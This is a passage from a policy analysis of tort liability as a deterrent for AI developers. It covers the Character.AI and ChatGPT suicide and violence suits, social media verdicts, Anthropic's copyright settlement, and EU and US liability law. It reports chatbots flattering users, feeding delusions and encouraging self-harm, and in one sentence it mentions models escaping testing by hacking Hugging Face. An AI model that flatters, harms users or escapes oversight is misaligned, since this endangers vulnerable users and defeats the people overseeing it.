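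All these schemes depend on courts holding developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks. If nobody can trace a cyberattack to a model, or a statute protects the developer, the liability insurer pays nothing and has no more reason than the developer to prevent the attack.

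## Does the record carry over to AI developers?

Developers and their insurers have a financial reason to prevent harm only if courts will make developers pay for it. American courts have faced that question since October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Frances and Pierre (2026) report that at least ten suits had been filed against that company and OpenAI by the end of 2025, and that seven of the ten users had killed themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

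### The first suits

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a judge brought together 12 suits from across California in February 2026. The order was published with San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The procedure is California's version of multidistrict litigation, except that one judge can also run the trials. Some plaintiffs had requested it, calling the cases a "newly emerging mass tort", and OpenAI supported the request. Adam Raine's father, whose suit was the oldest, objected. The order froze most work on every case until a new judge took over.

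The table sets these cases beside others against AI and social media companies.

| Litigation | Claim | Outcome | Sum | Change the company made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, from October 2024 | The app's design made teenagers dependent on it and led some to suicide | Judge let the main case proceed in May 2025; families settled with the company and Google in January 2026 | Undisclosed | Banned open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 |
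| ChatGPT, from August 2025 | The design encouraged suicide and delusions, and OpenAI tested it too little | Twelve cases coordinated in February 2026, with more joining | None reported | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Violence by ChatGPT users | The chatbot fed a killer's delusions or helped plan an attack | Federal judge let a murder-suicide case continue in April 2026 | None reported | New rules on when to tell the police, February 2026 |
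| Young woman against Meta and YouTube | Negligent design damaged her mental health | Los Angeles jury found for her in March 2026 | $6 million | Restricted Instagram accounts for teenagers, September 2024 |
| New Mexico against Meta | Meta misled the public about children's safety | Jury found for the state in March 2026 | $375 million | As above |
| Authors against Anthropic | Anthropic downloaded pirated books | Judge approved a settlement in July 2026 | $1.5 billion | Agreed to destroy the pirated files |

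The social media trials are the nearest precedent for the chatbot cases, because the plaintiffs in both blame designs that keep people using a product. The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether for a proceeding with thousands of cases going back to 2021, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). The plaintiff said she had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

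Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about what the company takes in every ten minutes. If each of the 3,137 federal actions pending in August were worth $6 million, the companies would owe about $19 billion, but they will owe less because other juries will reject some of the claims. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

### What prompted the safety changes

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would show a suicide hotline to users who mentioned harming themselves. A year later, it announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors. By then other families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven chatbot companies. Senators had also introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions the day before the announcement, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed to the ban.

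OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Newspapers also covered the death that day. OpenAI introduced the parental controls a month later, after the Commission's inquiry had begun.

Two other changes owed little to lawsuits. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and withdrew it within days because users mocked it online. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the press revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the attack without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company, which then loosened its criteria for alerting police. Families sued afterwards. Instagram's teenage accounts came eleven months after dozens of states sued Meta, but also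 weeks after the Senate passed a bill on children's safety online, and a year and a half before either verdict.

The timing shows that companies respond before they have paid anything, as Weil and Sacks would both expect. But parental controls and a ban on minors are the kind of partial fix Weil worries about, because they protect only children, and six of the ten users in the suits that Frances and Pierre count were adults.

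### Is a model a product?

Courts have usually treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will apply strict product liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In Garcia's case, the judge let the product claims proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product because Garcia's complaint was about its design, not the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Sharkey would drop the distinction between products and services and have courts ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

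Whether software counts as a product matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests. The Los Angeles plaintiff won on negligence after the state judge had ruled that social media platforms were not products. Most courts judge a product's design by a standard close to negligence, so a plaintiff who loses on product status can often use the same evidence to support another claim.

It matters more for companies further up the supply chain. Sharkey notes that California courts hold component makers to the same strict standard as makers of finished products. Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, partly on the claim that Google had supplied a component, and the judge allowed that part of the suit too. Ball feared roughly this situation when he imagined victims of the Manus agent suing Anthropic.

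### Is its output protected speech?

AI developers can argue that their product is free speech, a defense asbestos makers did not have. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* rejected that argument at an early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could consider it, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The argument is now before a federal court in Florida, in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

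Social media companies also relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from claims over what their users post. That protection applies poorly to a chatbot, because the chatbot generates the text itself. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises defendants, acknowledges that courts have been narrowing both defences.

Plaintiffs have adapted by challenging product features. The San Francisco petition cites a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and round-the-clock availability. Memory is easy to separate from speech, but flattery is harder because the defect is what the model writes.

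### Did the chatbot cause the death?

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is about causation. In a passage quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to contact people he trusted or a crisis line. Courts have also often treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation.

Statistics are unlikely to help the families. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. If talking to it raised their risk of suicide by a fifth, it would be responsible for one in six of their suicides, far short of the "more likely than not" that a plaintiff has to prove. Asbestos victims with mesothelioma avoided this problem because the disease rarely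 has another cause, which is not true of suicide.

But the families have a complete record of the exposure, which asbestos workers lacked. A chat log shows every message with its date, while no one could say how many fibres a worker had breathed in 1955 or whose products they came from. When a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 over threats from a former boyfriend who used ChatGPT, a judge ordered the company to hand over his chats within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Medical advice may produce the clearest cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died allege the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive.

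Developers have a reason to keep fewer logs if those logs help plaintiffs. Even complete logs may not help a plaintiff whose only injury is dependence. Mondaq's guide cites a federal ruling that New York product liability law requires a physical injury, which ended a claim over addiction to online gambling.

### Who answers for a user's crime?

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. The family says ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

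Ball's comparison with the telephone company is strongest here, but it weakens once the company listens to conversations. The woman in the stalking case says OpenAI failed to act for months, while OpenAI says it suspended the account on the day it first learned of the danger. If courts make liability depend on what a developer knew, a developer that scans conversations for threats will find it harder to plead ignorance. Ramakrishnan's worry about testing applies here too, and the remedy would again be a duty to look for danger.

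Asbestos law offers some help to plaintiffs suing AI developers. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company selling bare turbines could have to warn about asbestos that others added later. Sharkey, who discusses the case, thinks the developer of an image generator could similarly have to guard against users who adapt it to make abusive pictures. A court may soon consider a similar question. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to pause or move a proposed class action by women depicted in sexual deepfakes that users made with Musk's Grok model (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

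The record gives little reason to expect liability to do much to make AI developers prevent crimes by strangers whom nobody has reported. The think tank LawAI told senators that existing law would be too weak to deter criminal misuse adequately.

### Speed and competition

Chatbot injuries reach court much sooner than asbestos diseases did, which favours liability as a deterrent. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. If a chatbot case takes three years to reach a payment, a company that discounts at 8% values each dollar of it at 79 cents when it decides how careful to be, compared with 3 cents for a cigarette maker in 1953. The managers who released the product will probably still be at the company when it pays.

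Competition can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. The Raines say OpenAI rushed its testing to release GPT-4o before a rival Google launch. When OpenAI replaced that model in August 2025, many users protested losing a companion they were fond of, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to punish dangerous products, but some of these customers wanted the trait that the plaintiffs call a defect.

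Lawsuits can reduce this pressure if they threaten every competitor at once. Galasso and Luo found that medical device companies changed their plans when a rival was sued, even though they had not been sued themselves. A rule that all developers must pay for the same harm puts none of them at a disadvantage, whereas a developer that voluntarily makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to the others.

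### How Anthropic absorbed $1.5 billion

The only very large payment by an AI developer so far was to settle a copyright claim, not a safety one. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones, and he then allowed authors to sue as a class. The law sets damages for wilful copying at up to $150,000 a work, whether or not the author can show a loss. With about 482,000 books at stake, Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion, when investors valued it at about $183 billion. It settled for roughly $3,000 a book, payable in four instalments over two years.

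The law firm Edelson (2026) calls this the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case. It equaled about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at the early 2026 rate and just over 1% of the cash reported in its prospectus. Anthropic later raised far more than it paid.

If buying and scanning a book costs $50, lawful copies of all the titles would have cost $24 million, about a sixtieth of the settlement. A company that expected to pay $1.5 billion would have bought them, unless the piracy saved valuable time. A head start that adds 0.1% to the value of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $1.5 billion. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning books in 2024, before the authors sued, so the suit did not cause that change.

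The case moved quickly because copyright law removed the obstacles that slow mass torts. The authors could list the books, and they could collect damages without proving a loss or showing what caused an illness. A legislature could do the same for other small harms by fixing a sum for each victim. Writers who preferred to sue on their own have had a harder time. In 2026 a judge made one group split its case against Anthropic and five other companies into separate suits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

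### The rules developers now face

In the United States, AI developers face liability mainly under state common law and under consumer protection statutes that an attorney general can usually enforce without proving that anyone was hurt. New Mexico's $375 million came from penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege mainly that it made false promises about safety. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

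The European Union has settled by statute many of the questions that American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in software, including AI systems. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The Directive also removes member states' option to cap total liability for a series of identical defects.

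The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has large gaps. Only people can claim, not companies, and damage to property or data used solely for work doesn't count. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a good deal when a new model behaves in unfamiliar ways.

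Congress has several proposals before it:

- Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would class AI systems as products.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September 2026 draft that would give developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.
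- Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, covers a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators liable, in civil and criminal law, when AI agents hack into computers.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, is a discussion draft of 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

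On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Trahan's draft would help bystanders, and Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies that liability matters most for them. The September draft could have the opposite effect. If it overrode state AI laws without a savings clause, developers would probably argue that it also barred ordinary tort claims, just as Monsanto successfully argued that federal law barred claims about its label. Illinois SB 3444 would have limited tort claims directly.

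### Diffuse harms

AI cases involving injuries to users look more like the railways and hospitals than like DuPont. The victims know which company to sue, the harm appears within months, the evidence is on the company's servers, and the largest defendants can pay. In line with Schwartz's moderate claim, it is reasonable to expect lawsuits to prevent some of this harm, perhaps a good deal of it, but far from all.

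Private suits should work least well where a chatbot slightly worsens a common problem. Nobody can identify the people it made more depressed or less able to think for themselves, and losses from bad tax advice will often be too small to sue over. The states' suits partly cover these harms, since Bernard and Hendrix list poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking among the harms alleged. Whether OpenAI is penalized will depend on what it promised rather than on how much harm it did.

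### Catastrophic harms

No AI developer has yet faced a suit over mass deaths, because AI has not caused any. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (2026) is about whether anyone could sue before such a disaster. In federal court a plaintiff generally needs an injury that has happened or is about to happen, so a small chance of disaster at an unknown date does not qualify.

Iowa has come closest to getting around this problem. Its suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the escape in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A state can bring such a claim without waiting for a victim who lost enough to sue. If it succeeds, it would give developers a reason to fear near misses, though the penalty would depend on the number of violations, whereas Weil proposes basing it on how bad the disaster might have been.

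Plaintiffs' advantages in the chatbot cases shrink at this scale. A developer has no logs of a criminal's copy of published weights, and the harm might exceed what even the richest developers own. If a computer worm did $10 billion of damage in Europe and businesses bore 95% of it, the new Directive would cover at most $500 million. The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act would make it easier to hold a developer responsible for its agents, but a civil suit under either would still come after the harm. The September Senate draft would let the government block a model, which could stop a release before anyone is hurt.
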